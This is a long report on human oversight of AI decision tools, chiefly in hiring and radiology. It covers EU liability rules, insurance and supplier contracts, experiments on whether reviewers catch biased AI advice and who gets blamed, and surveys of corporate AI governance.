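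The directive does not help the rejected applicants. It compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. It does not cover lost jobs, refused loans or discrimination. It covers software but not information alone, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is a product defect or just a false statement.

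### The directive that the EU withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have covered losses like the applicants'. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered developers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved a relevant fault, and it was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

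If a deployer failed to monitor the system as the instructions required, that would have counted as a fault. Suppose the hiring tool rejected people automatically, and the manual told the employer to pause it whenever audio warnings became frequent. If the employer ignored the warnings, an applicant with a bad recording could have relied on the presumption and would not have had to show how the poor audio led to her score of 41.

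According to its recitals, the proposal was not meant to cover cases in which the AI only gave advice and a person made the decision, because claimants could trace the harm to that person. This gap would have allowed an employer to argue that a recruiter's approval took each rejection outside the directive, even if the recruiter had spent only 12 seconds on each file.

Without the directive, these claims depend on national law. German law generally requires claimants to prove fault. French law can hold the keeper of a thing liable without fault, though lawyers disagree about whether software counts as a thing. EU discrimination law already shifts part of the burden of proof to an employer once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination. That helps the 20 applicants if they can share what they know with each other, but one applicant with a rejection email has very little evidence.

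### What insurers cover

If the hiring company's insurer paid the $700,000, it would usually be under a specialised policy for employment claims. A firm's general liability policy covers many other losses that AI could cause, such as injuries to visitors or libel in an advertisement. That cover became less certain in January 2026, when Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest clause has no exception for output that a person has checked, so hiring a reviewer would not restore the cover.

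The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* warns that these exclusions and suppliers' 12-month caps may together leave banks with uncovered losses. The concern is reasonable, but each insurer decides whether to use the clauses, so a bank has to check its own policy.

Other insurers have begun selling cover specifically for AI. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) reports that policies with limits in the tens of millions per organisation appeared during 2025 and 2026. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched an AI policy through the Lloyd's of London insurance market in 2025. It covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, which gives the insurer a reason to test the tool itself.

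An insurer could make human review a condition of cover, charge less where it exists, or ask about it on the application form. Most commercial policies are private, so it is hard to establish how often insurers do any of these. Even the answer on a form can matter. If the hiring company states that a recruiter reviews every rejection, but her log shows that she approved 300 in an hour, the insurer has grounds to dispute the claim. A company with nominal oversight could end up worse off than one that admitted it had none and paid a higher premium.

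### Can an insurer tell whether people are still able to take over?

Bauer asks whether insurance could help clients identify firms whose staff can still catch AI mistakes. A polished report no longer proves that its author is competent, because an AI could have written it. A firm can instead promise to pay the client if an AI error gets through. This promise costs a skilled firm less because its staff catch more errors, so offering it can show competence, much as a long warranty shows a carmaker's confidence in its car.

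In Bauer's illustrative figures, the AI fails on 25 percent of jobs, and a client can prove 60 percent of the failures that nobody catches. A skilled firm catches 83.8 percent of failures and an unskilled one catches 17.3 percent. If each promises $100,000, the expected payout per job is

skilled: 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.162 × $100,000 = $2,430

unskilled: 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.827 × $100,000 = $12,405.

The difference of $9,975 discourages the unskilled firm from making the same promise. But the promise is credible only if the firm can pay. Suppose the firm has $100,000 of its own and an insurer adds $150,000, so that it can promise $250,000 and bear 40 percent of each payout. If the insurer charges skilled and unskilled firms the same premium, their expected costs differ only because of the share they pay themselves, which is still $100,000 per payout. The difference in expected costs is therefore still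 $9,975, and the larger promise does no more to distinguish the skilled firm from the unskilled one.

An insurer that can tell the firms apart changes this result by charging the unskilled firm more. With perfect audits and premiums 25 percent above expected losses, the difference rises to about $28,700. Bauer concludes that insurance makes the promise more informative only in proportion to how well the insurer inspects the firm. Shared premiums also make skilled firms subsidise unskilled ones, which weakens the incentive to keep staff practised.

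Inspection can also undermine the promise, because clients may learn an audit's results from brokers or tender documents and no longer need the promise as evidence. In the model's illustration, if clients learn 35 percent of what the insurer finds out, the promise works for the widest range of jobs when audits identify the firm's type 82 percent of the time. If clients learn 95 percent, that optimal audit accuracy falls to 15.5 percent. Clients may lose nothing, since they get the information either way.

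The model assumes that an insurer can assess people's ability to take over, but doesn't test this. Bauer suggests that insurers look at training logs, staffing rosters and drills in handling exceptions. A roster shows that a radiologist was on duty, but not that she could still read a scan unaided. Seeding errors to see whether she catches them would provide better evidence. Bauer works for a compliance firm, which might benefit if insurers demanded such audits, though this doesn't affect the mathematics.

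Insurance also can't preserve the signal indefinitely. Bauer assumes that as the AI improves, even firms with unskilled staff save more of their jobs, so the gap between skilled and unskilled firms narrows. The cost of issuing and administering the promise doesn't fall as the gap narrows, so eventually the promise is worthwhile only for very large jobs. Yin and colleagues found a similar problem with reviewers' pay, but they could offset it by deliberately inserting errors.

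### Does the loss fall on the party least able to inspect the model?

Critics of these contracts argue that they put the loss on the party that knows least about the model. The hiring company cannot examine the chatbot's training data or see why it marks someone down, and may not know when the model has changed. OpenAI's agreement requires it to notify customers of an update that materially reduces what the service can do. An update could change which applicants score well without reducing what the service can do, so the contract might not give the company the kind of notice that the bank needed for its weekly lending model.

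Suppliers can reply that only the customer controls how the system is used. The same chatbot might write a birthday poem or reject a job applicant, and the supplier doesn't set the cutoff for applicants or decide that a recruiter should clear 300 files in an hour. Anthropic's help page *I'm planning to launch a product using Claude* calls safety "a shared responsibility" and describes committed partners as "a second line of defense". A supplier that had to pay for every misuse might also refuse to sell to hospitals and employers, or charge them far more.

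The reply is persuasive for mistakes visible in a single file. A recruiter with enough time can see that the chatbot has misread a CV, and her employer decides how much time she gets. The reply is much weaker for patterns across many files. Suppose 30 of the 300 applicants are non-native speakers, and 15 percent of them pass the screening, compared with 20 percent of the others. At the higher rate, only one or two more of them would have passed, so the gap could easily be chance. The supplier could run the same test on 100,000 invented applications. If the test cost $1 million and the supplier had 10,000 such customers, that would be $100 per customer, and no customer could run as good a test for that price.

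These contracts therefore shift more liability to employers than the suppliers' argument justifies. Employers control how the system is used, which is a good reason for them to pay when they ignore the instructions or rush their reviewers. That control does not justify making them also pay, without limit, when applicants sue the supplier over a fault that only the supplier could have found. A better contract might leave losses from careless use with the employer, raise the supplier's liability cap for faults that only it could have found, and require it to disclose test results and announce updates.

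Suppliers accept different terms from some buyers. In its agreement for federal agencies, OpenAI dropped the customer's indemnity and lifted the cap on its own liability for injury or death caused by its negligence. American law generally stops agencies from promising open-ended indemnities, so bargaining power alone doesn't explain the change, but the agreement shows that OpenAI can do business without an indemnity from the customer. A company spending $24,000 a year has no such law to rely on and will usually have to accept the standard terms. It can still choose what to use the chatbot for, and if it can't afford a $700,000 loss, it should probably not use the chatbot to rank applicants.

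## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors and who gets blamed

An employer that ranks applicants with a chatbot relies on its recruiter to notice when the ranking is unfair. Researchers can test whether people notice by showing them applications with AI recommendations, some of them deliberately bad, and counting how often people follow the bad ones. They assign the recommendations at random, so any consistent difference in the choices must come from the recommendations rather than from differences between the people.

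### People who follow biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 528 American adults recruited online. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, then had four minutes to pick three applicants to interview. Four applicants were equally qualified. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the group. The fifth had worked in a different occupation. Participants chose without help in the first round and saw simulated AI recommendations in the next three.

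Participants who picked three of the four qualified applicants always favored one race by two to one. Without AI recommendations, they favored the white applicants for high-status jobs 49 percent of the time. That share rose to 90 percent when the AI recommended both white applicants and neither of the others, and fell to 9 percent when it did the reverse. Wilson and colleagues also tested a milder bias copied from the preferences of real language models. Those recommendations favored white applicants for high-status jobs about 74 percent of the time, and participants did so 75 percent of the time.

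Participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were still swayed by them. Their chance of favoring white applicants for high-status jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white applicants. Hiring experience made no clear difference to how much the AI influenced participants.

The participants had some excuse. Nobody had asked them to look for bias, and because the four qualified applicants were equally good, using the AI to break the tie did not make any single choice worse. The unfairness shows only across many choices, much as the hiring manager in Gaube and colleagues' example could not see the pattern that the technician saw. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reviewers pass on a bias than that they would accept a plainly bad applicant. Some participants weren't paying much attention, though. Wilson and colleagues discarded 345 of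 2,300 choices, or 15 percent, because those choices included the unqualified fifth applicant, whom the AI never recommended.

### Professionals who override the AI for their own reasons

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding numbers and decided how much of an investment to pay back. Each professional earned money according to how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

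About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both, favoring men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had and warned the generic group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no difference to how closely people followed the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed it in 55 percent of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. Choosing at random between the two applicants in each pair would have matched the advice half the time. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by following the advice every time.

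Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Professionals working alone tended to favor women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. Germans and Italians each tended to prefer candidates of their own nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this overriding as aversion to algorithms, the opposite of automation bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the same research centre, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

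Wilson's participants copied the AI almost exactly, while Gaudeul's largely ignored theirs. The most likely reason is that Gaudeul's applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, so the professionals had their own reasons for choosing among them. In both experiments, a biased AI still moved the overall results toward its bias despite human oversight.

For a firm worried about discrimination, this makes a stronger case for fixing the tool than for warning the reviewer. But fixing the lending model by removing gender and nationality lowered its measured accuracy from 91.7 to 84.5 percent. The researchers did not check either figure on a separate set of applicants.

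In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they saw their job as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. An employer could provide both, but would find it harder to make someone object to a preference she thinks the employer shares.

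### Does a better tool make reviewers careless?

The best-known test of whether good AI makes people stop checking is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge applicants' mathematical ability from 44 résumés that did not state it. Some recruiters had no AI, some had a tool that was right 75 percent of the time, and some had one that was right 85 percent. Recruiters with the better tool spent less time and effort on each résumé than those with the weaker one, and Dell'Acqua concluded that they also judged applicants less well.

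The finding about effort is more convincing than the one about results. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) worked out the recruiters' accuracy from the paper's regression results.

| Recruiters who had | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 72.3% |
| The weaker tool | 75% | 75.4% |
| The better tool | 85% | 74.4% |

The two groups with AI differed by one percentage point. The difference was statistically significant only on a measure that also accounted for how confident the recruiters were, and even then barely. The recruiters also read different descriptions of the two tools. One tool was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other to have performed "well" and made "some", so the wording may have affected the recruiters more than the accuracy did. Collins expects the results on time and effort to hold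 up better than the headline result.

He also draws a different lesson, that recruiters with the better tool intervened too much, or at least at the wrong moments. They overrode so much good advice that they lost more than ten points of accuracy, and the employer would have made better choices if they had done nothing. Most of Gaudeul's professionals also intervened too much and would have earned more by deferring. But an employer that lets an accurate tool decide alone also accepts any discrimination built into it, as Gaudeul's generic AI shows.

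More expertise doesn't remove the opposite risk of following an AI when it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Neither of the newer hiring experiments repeats Dell'Acqua's test of how the AI's accuracy affects reviewers. Wilson and colleagues varied the AI's bias. Gaudeul's generic hiring model was more accurate than the fair one (91.3 percent compared with 84.5), but the two also differed in bias, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of accuracy.

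### Paying people to think for themselves

If people accept bad advice to save effort, their employer might pay them to make the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start with a reviewer who can either accept the AI's answer or work out her own. She accepts when

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ/(γ + β),

where P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the reviewer are right, λ is the cost of her effort, γ is her reward for a correct answer and β is her penalty for a wrong one. Suppose she would be right 80 percent of the time, her effort costs 1, and the reward and penalty add up to 10. She will then accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 70 percent of the time, although her own answer would be better than that of an AI at 75 percent. A bonus of λ/P(H), here 1.25, for each correct answer she works out herself removes the distortion.

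The experiment included 180 American adults, 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to name the objects in 30 distorted pictures, and saw the AI's answer and confidence level for each one. All three pay schemes had the same maximum payment.

| | Ordinary pay | Bonus on every picture | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p, plus 3p for solving it alone | 3p, plus 6p for solving it alone on eligible pictures |
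| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve it alone, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Pictures finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people rely on the AI far less. The bonus on every picture did not make them more accurate, because many clicked "solve" and then entered what the AI had suggested. In some cases they honestly agreed with the AI, but participants also admitted doing this for the money.

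Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus improved accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak. The overall gain is one percentage point, or 0.09 of a standard deviation. With 60 people per group, a difference that size would ordinarily give a *t* statistic of about 0.5, and significance requires roughly 2. Holstein and colleagues report 5.04 from a weighted analysis. By the same arithmetic, the larger gain on pictures where people tend to beat the AI would give about 1.4, also below the threshold. The drop in reliance is large enough that it would remain under any reasonable method of analysis.

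The group with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly, so its members got about 15.4 pictures right in five minutes on average, compared with 16.3 under ordinary pay. That difference would matter to a firm with a queue of work, and an employer would want the bonus only where a wrong answer does much more harm than a delay.

Holstein and colleagues' bonus rewards a reviewer for doing the work herself, whereas Yin and colleagues would reward her for correcting an error planted in the AI's answers. A reviewer can earn the first bonus by copying the AI, but not the second, because the AI's answer on a planted item is deliberately wrong. That is a good reason to expect planting errors to work better, but it is untested. Yin and colleagues assumed how reviewers would respond, and Holstein and colleagues did not pay anyone for catching planted errors.

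### Explanations, accountability and time

Developers often add explanations to help reviewers judge an AI's recommendation. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations in a field experiment with 228 evaluators and 48 entries in a real competition for ideas to improve global health. Some evaluators screened entries without AI, some saw only its recommendation, and some also saw a written rationale. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), says that the AI was GPT-4 and that the evaluators included 72 experts and 156 community screeners.

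Across 3,002 decisions, Lane and Boussioux found that explanations led screeners, who had a lot to read, to rely more on the AI instead of judging its advice better. They call this an oversight paradox. The explanations may also have led screeners to reject promising but unconventional ideas. A fluent explanation gives a busy person a reason to stop reading, and wrong recommendations come with equally fluent explanations. A button that plays the recording may help the recruiter more than a sentence about why an applicant scored 41.

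Holding people accountable has worked better, though the evidence is old. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. The effect depended on what people expected to answer for, so an employer that judges its recruiters on speed may not get the same benefit.

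Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing applicants. Many workplaces use this sorting exercise to show staff their unconscious biases. Taking the test first moved choices away from racial stereotypes by up to 13 percentage points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this evidence isn't enough to justify buying the training.

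An employer can't learn from Wilson's experiment or Holstein's how much time to give reviewers for each file, because everyone in them worked under the same time limit. Wilson's participants had four minutes for five résumés, or 48 seconds each, which is four times as long as the recruiter with 12 seconds per file, and they still reproduced most of the AI's bias. More time would surely help reviewers catch mistakes that are visible in a single file, but it would help much less with patterns across many files.

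Of these measures, pay had the largest effect on whether people tried to form their own view, and accountability has the clearest evidence of reducing errors. The fair AI changed the outcome without relying on the reviewer to catch errors.

### What mock jurors think of a doctor who disagrees with AI

Reviewers also have to consider how others will judge them if something goes wrong. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 ordinary people to act as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, the radiologist had missed a stroke patient's brain bleed. The researchers randomly varied what each participant read about AI.

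| What participants read about the brain bleed | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but the share of participants who sided against him ranged from a third to three-quarters. A missed bleed is much harder to defend if a machine had flagged it. If the machine missed it too, the radiologist fares about the same as if he had worked alone, or perhaps slightly better.

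Radiologists therefore have a reason to accept even the AI alarms they think are false. A patient sent for an unnecessary second scan seldom sues, but one whose doctor dismissed a correct warning has a strong case. Radiologists are under less pressure to accept an all-clear, because half of the participants still sided with the patient when the radiologist had agreed with a wrong one.

Error rates helped the defence because, in Bernstein's view, people tend to assume AI gets everything right. A hospital therefore has a legal reason to measure how often its tool is wrong.

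The order in which the radiologist works also affects blame. In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7 percent when he had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 52.9 percent when he had looked twice, first alone and then with the AI. Participants apparently gave him credit for forming his own opinion, even though he had missed the bleed twice.

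Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a health-care publication, that practices face a trade-off: reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability when the radiologist misses something. If one such lawsuit arose for every 50,000 scans, losing it cost $1 million, and these votes translated directly into verdicts, reading twice would save about $218,000 per lawsuit, or $4.36 per scan. A first look that takes three minutes of a radiologist's time probably costs more than that. To justify the expense, a hospital would also have to expect better diagnoses, which the experiment did not measure because it looked only at blame.

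A radiologist could save effort by making the first reading a formality. If the software prompts her to record an opinion before it shows the AI's result, she could click "normal" after five seconds, and the log would still show two readings. She would resemble the surgeon in De Chiara and colleagues' model, who checks because checking protects her. But a patient's lawyer could ask for the timestamps. According to AJMC, nobody knows whether a double read reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality too.

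### Does following the AI protect a doctor?

Some legal scholars feared that doctors might ignore good AI recommendations when these were unusual, because malpractice law rewards doctors for giving the standard treatment and following unusual advice would be a legal risk. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts and have no lay juries in these cases.

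Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. Grouping the average ratings by the dose the patient received makes the AI's influence easier to see.

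| Participants | Dose given | AI had advised this dose | AI had advised the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German doctors | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

The Americans rated the doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI agreed, whichever dose the doctor gave. Among the German doctors, the AI's agreement had the largest effect when the doctor gave a nonstandard dose, raising the rating by 0.76 points, but it had almost no effect among German adults in that situation. All three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who gave a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice.

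These effects are modest, but they are in the same direction as Bernstein's much larger ones. Every average is above the midpoint of the scale, even though the patient came to harm in every version. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not be a barrier to using AI in this kind of medicine. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Michael Bruno, who worked with Bernstein on the follow-up, calls liability a potential barrier to investment in the technology. Both could be right, because the attitudes that make it safe to follow an AI also make it dangerous to overrule one, which an overseer must be able to do.

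### Does a human reviewer draw blame away from the company?

None of these mock trials can answer this question, because participants judged the doctor and could not blame the hospital or the company that built the AI.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues had participants read about a pedestrian killed by a car that a person and a computer controlled jointly. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the computer. When both had, they blamed the computer less. Awad and colleagues worried that the public would therefore underreact to faulty systems.

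Office work with AI usually goes wrong in the same way. For example, the tool gives an applicant the wrong score and the recruiter approves it, so both have made a mistake. If people judge hiring as they judge car crashes, the tool's developer benefits from the recruiter's involvement even if the recruiter never corrects a score. The recruiter's employer normally pays either way, so it gains little beyond a simpler explanation, that one employee made a mistake and has had more training. Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the same outcome, and real accidents illustrate it better than hypothetical ones.

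The recruiter herself may not feel responsible. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, people who had no meaningful choice felt less connected to the crash. If a firm gives her only 12 seconds per file, outsiders could hold her responsible even though she doesn't feel responsible, which is a very poor way to get careful work.

### Does effort fall as the theory predicts?

Bastani and Cachon's contracting paradox depends on the claim that people check less as AI improves, unless their employer pays them more and more to be careful. Part of this claim has good support. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters put in less effort when they had the better tool, and in Holstein's, participants changed their behavior sharply when the pay for effort changed by a few pence.

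The professionals in Gaudeul's experiment did not behave as the theory predicts. They earned more when they chose well, and the easiest way to choose well was to take the AI's advice, but they kept overriding it. Reviewers who cared only about money and effort would have followed the advice. These professionals trusted their own opinions of the applicants. A firm that worries only about lazy reviewers would miss this problem, and could make it worse by paying reviewers to think for themselves.

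Experiments also can't easily test the theory's most striking predictions, such as a severe paradox when the AI errs 1 percent of the time. At that rate, a recruiter who reviewed 44 résumés would most likely see no errors, and all 181 of Dell'Acqua's recruiters together would see about 80. Giving each of them 20 errors to catch would take 2,000 résumés per person. Researchers can plant extra errors, but participants may then notice that the tool is often wrong and start checking. Yin and colleagues recommend planting errors to produce that effect.

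The experiments are also too short. Wilson's participants worked for about 25 minutes and earned $8.65. A recruiter uses the same tool for years, while her manager looks at her output and her colleagues clear their files faster. A short online task can't show whether fear of losing her job would make her more careful than a paid volunteer or lead her to approve everything.

People's habits with a tool also change over time. Megan Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions when the state gave them a risk-scoring tool but later drifted back toward their old practice, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. An experiment in the first month would have found a strong effect, while one two years later might have found hardly any. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments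 in which the same people use an algorithm repeatedly. An employer could run one by having half of its recruiters record their own judgment before seeing the score, then comparing the two groups' decisions after six months.

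## Surveys and interviews: what firms and their staff report

To find out how many companies have told anyone to check a scoring tool, researchers usually ask the companies or their staff, because an experiment can show how recruiters respond to the tool but not how common such instructions are. The answers vary a great deal depending on who asks, who replies and what counts as a yes. Several of the organisations that ask also sell help with AI governance, so they benefit when companies appear to need it.

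The broadest source, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), relies mainly on published documents. A language model read the annual reports, policies and websites of 2,972 companies and recorded only explicit statements. Analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, repeats some of these figures alongside results from BSI's own 2025 survey and from one by Foundry, a technology publisher.

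Other surveys question individuals. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) gives early results from a poll of IT auditors, security specialists and people in similar jobs. *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree* (Gerut, 2026) describes the consultancy Pearl Meyer's survey of directors and executives. Anandarajan (2026) describes a Drexel University survey of data professionals. Frimpong et al. studied where formal responsibility for AI lies within organisations.

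| Survey | Who ran it | Who or what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | A charity and a UN agency, with support from investors | Public documents of 2,972 companies, plus some companies' replies |
| BSI's own survey | A standards body that sells training and other services for managing AI | More than 850 business leaders in eight countries |
| Foundry, as reported by BSI | A technology publisher | 662 IT leaders and 249 business users |
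| ISACA | A professional association that sells training | More than 3,400 professionals |
| Pearl Meyer, as reported by Gerut | A consultancy on executive pay and leadership | 108 directors and executives |
| Drexel, as reported by Anandarajan | A university business school | More than 500 data professionals |
| Frimpong et al. | Researchers | 351 organisations |

Drexel's survey may also have had a commercial partner. According to Drexel News' *Why CEOs Must Own The Data Behind AI Decisions* (2026), the same research centre produced a report that year with Precisely, a software company. But that report may have used a different survey.

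In a survey of individuals, a percentage is a share of the people who answered. If five employees of one bank answer, the survey could count that bank five times, and each employee may know only part of what the bank does.

### Committees, policies and named owners

Of the 2,972 companies, 40 percent report that their board or a committee oversees AI. 12.4 percent report a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems. The rest either said they had no such policy or said nothing about it, and the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO do not separate the two. A company that said nothing may still have a policy, such as a bank with a detailed rule on who checks its lending model but no reason to publish it.

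Others often leave out this caveat when they repeat the figure. BSI lists the figure alongside answers from ordinary surveys as a sign of how mature companies' governance is. The data come from the project's first year, so they can't show a trend, but the information company Thomson Reuters claims that the gap between the speed of adoption and meaningful human oversight is growing.

Of the 836 companies that report any kind of AI impact assessment, about 240 (28.7 percent) also report an oversight policy, compared with roughly 130 (6 percent) of the other 2,136 companies. Assessing a tool's risks may lead a company to assign someone to watch it, but it is at least as likely that companies with large legal departments disclose more of everything.

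Surveys differ widely on how many companies have formal AI governance. In BSI's own survey, 24 percent of business leaders said they had an AI governance programme. In Foundry's, 83 percent of respondents had an AI steering committee or task force, or intended to set one up, so the figure includes companies that had not yet formed one. BSI also reports that 34 percent of large enterprises have a governance programme, compared with 16 percent of small and medium-sized ones. This gap is less surprising, because a firm with 20 employees may be able to keep track of who bought its AI tools without a formal programme.

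A committee may also do very little. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO cite a Deloitte survey in which only 14 percent of boards regularly discussed AI. A board that seldom discusses AI can hardly be overseeing it, but subtracting 14 from 40 wouldn't give the share with oversight in name only, because the two figures come from different samples.

There is even less evidence of working arrangements. About 31 percent of the companies report a team or other resource for AI governance, 15.4 percent say they can trace a system's ethical effects to a responsible person or organisation, and 2.7 percent report a formal register of their AI models. A company without a list of its AI tools can't be sure that each one has an owner. Some companies surely keep registers they have never mentioned in public.

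### Who owns AI risk

Directors and executives disagree about who is in charge. According to Gerut, 90 percent of the directors in Pearl Meyer's survey said that leading AI belongs with the C-suite, meaning a company's most senior executives, and the people who report to them. The executives gave four main answers:

| Who is accountable for AI strategy | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| The C-suite as a group | 32% |
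| The level below the C-suite | 22% |
| Individual business leaders | 27% |
| Heads of functions such as HR, finance and legal | 17% |

The directors' answer combines the executives' first two answers, which total 54 percent, so the two groups disagree less than it appears. Still, 44 percent of executives would look elsewhere for the owner. Only 108 people responded in all, so a few of them could shift any of these figures by several points.

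Directors also cared more about who owns AI, with 45 percent ranking clear executive ownership and decision rights among the top three factors in being ready for AI, compared with 22 percent of executives. Peter Thies of Pearl Meyer explained that executives aren't very concerned about who owns AI because so many of them have something to do with it. That is a fair description of how companies use AI, but it leaves unclear whom an engineer should call when a tool starts rejecting the wrong people.

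ISACA's respondents were no closer to agreement on who would be ultimately responsible. Twenty-eight percent named the board or executives, 18 percent the chief information or technology officer, and 13 percent the chief information security officer, while 20 percent did not know. The respondents work in audit, security and governance, so they are more likely than most employees to know who is responsible if their company has decided.

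In BSI's survey, 31 percent of chief executives said they were primarily responsible for AI strategy, investment and risk. In a McKinsey survey from July 2024, 28 percent of respondents at companies using AI said the chief executive oversaw its governance, though the share was lower at large companies. McKinsey, like Pearl Meyer, sells advice on such matters.

Other companies have appointed a chief AI officer. HSBC and Deloitte's British firm named their first in 2026. BSI found more than 20,000 senior executives with AI in their job titles on LinkedIn, where people write their own titles. The drug company Moderna instead gave the task to an executive who runs both HR and technology. BSI found little evidence that any of these arrangements works better than the others or prevents more failures.

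According to BSI, companies typically create the post of chief AI officer to drive strategy, speed up adoption and manage budgets. An officer whose success depends on how many departments use AI has a reason to keep a questionable system running, and is therefore a doubtful choice for deciding when to stop it. A company can address this by letting a risk or compliance executive suspend a tool without the chief AI officer's consent.

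IDC's *The Chief AI Officer* (2026), which Microsoft paid for, argues that AI governance needs clear executive owners. It also reports how 894 respondents expected to control the spread of AI agents in the coming year. Because these answers describe plans, they are poor evidence of what companies were doing at the time.

Frimpong et al. examined the authority, resources and organisational position of AI governance roles, not just their titles. Where formal roles existed, they usually sat below executive level and lacked sufficient authority. The researchers sorted the 351 organisations by similarity into four groups: those with no governance, symbolic governance, operational governance, and governance built into their structure. The groups differed mainly in how well the roles fitted into the organisation, rather than in whether the roles existed.

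This gives only limited support to the suspicion that some posts exist for appearance, because sorting organisations by similarity will produce groups even if they vary by small degrees, and the researchers choose what to call those groups. Frimpong et al. also leave for later research whether the better-organised firms have fewer ethical or compliance problems. The survey therefore doesn't test whether a weak title causes poor oversight, though that is plausible.

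### What people say about checking

In ISACA's poll, 36 percent of respondents said people approve most AI-generated actions before they take effect. Another 26 percent said people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11 percent said people step in only when alerted. Twenty percent did not know how people oversee AI decisions at their organisation.

ISACA presents this as a sign that many AI actions happen without human oversight. But reviewing selected decisions is a form of oversight, and so is responding to alerts if the alerts are good. In total, 73 percent of respondents described some arrangement of this kind. Their answers don't show how well the oversight works, because an employer could choose the first answer even if its recruiter approved 300 rejections in an hour.

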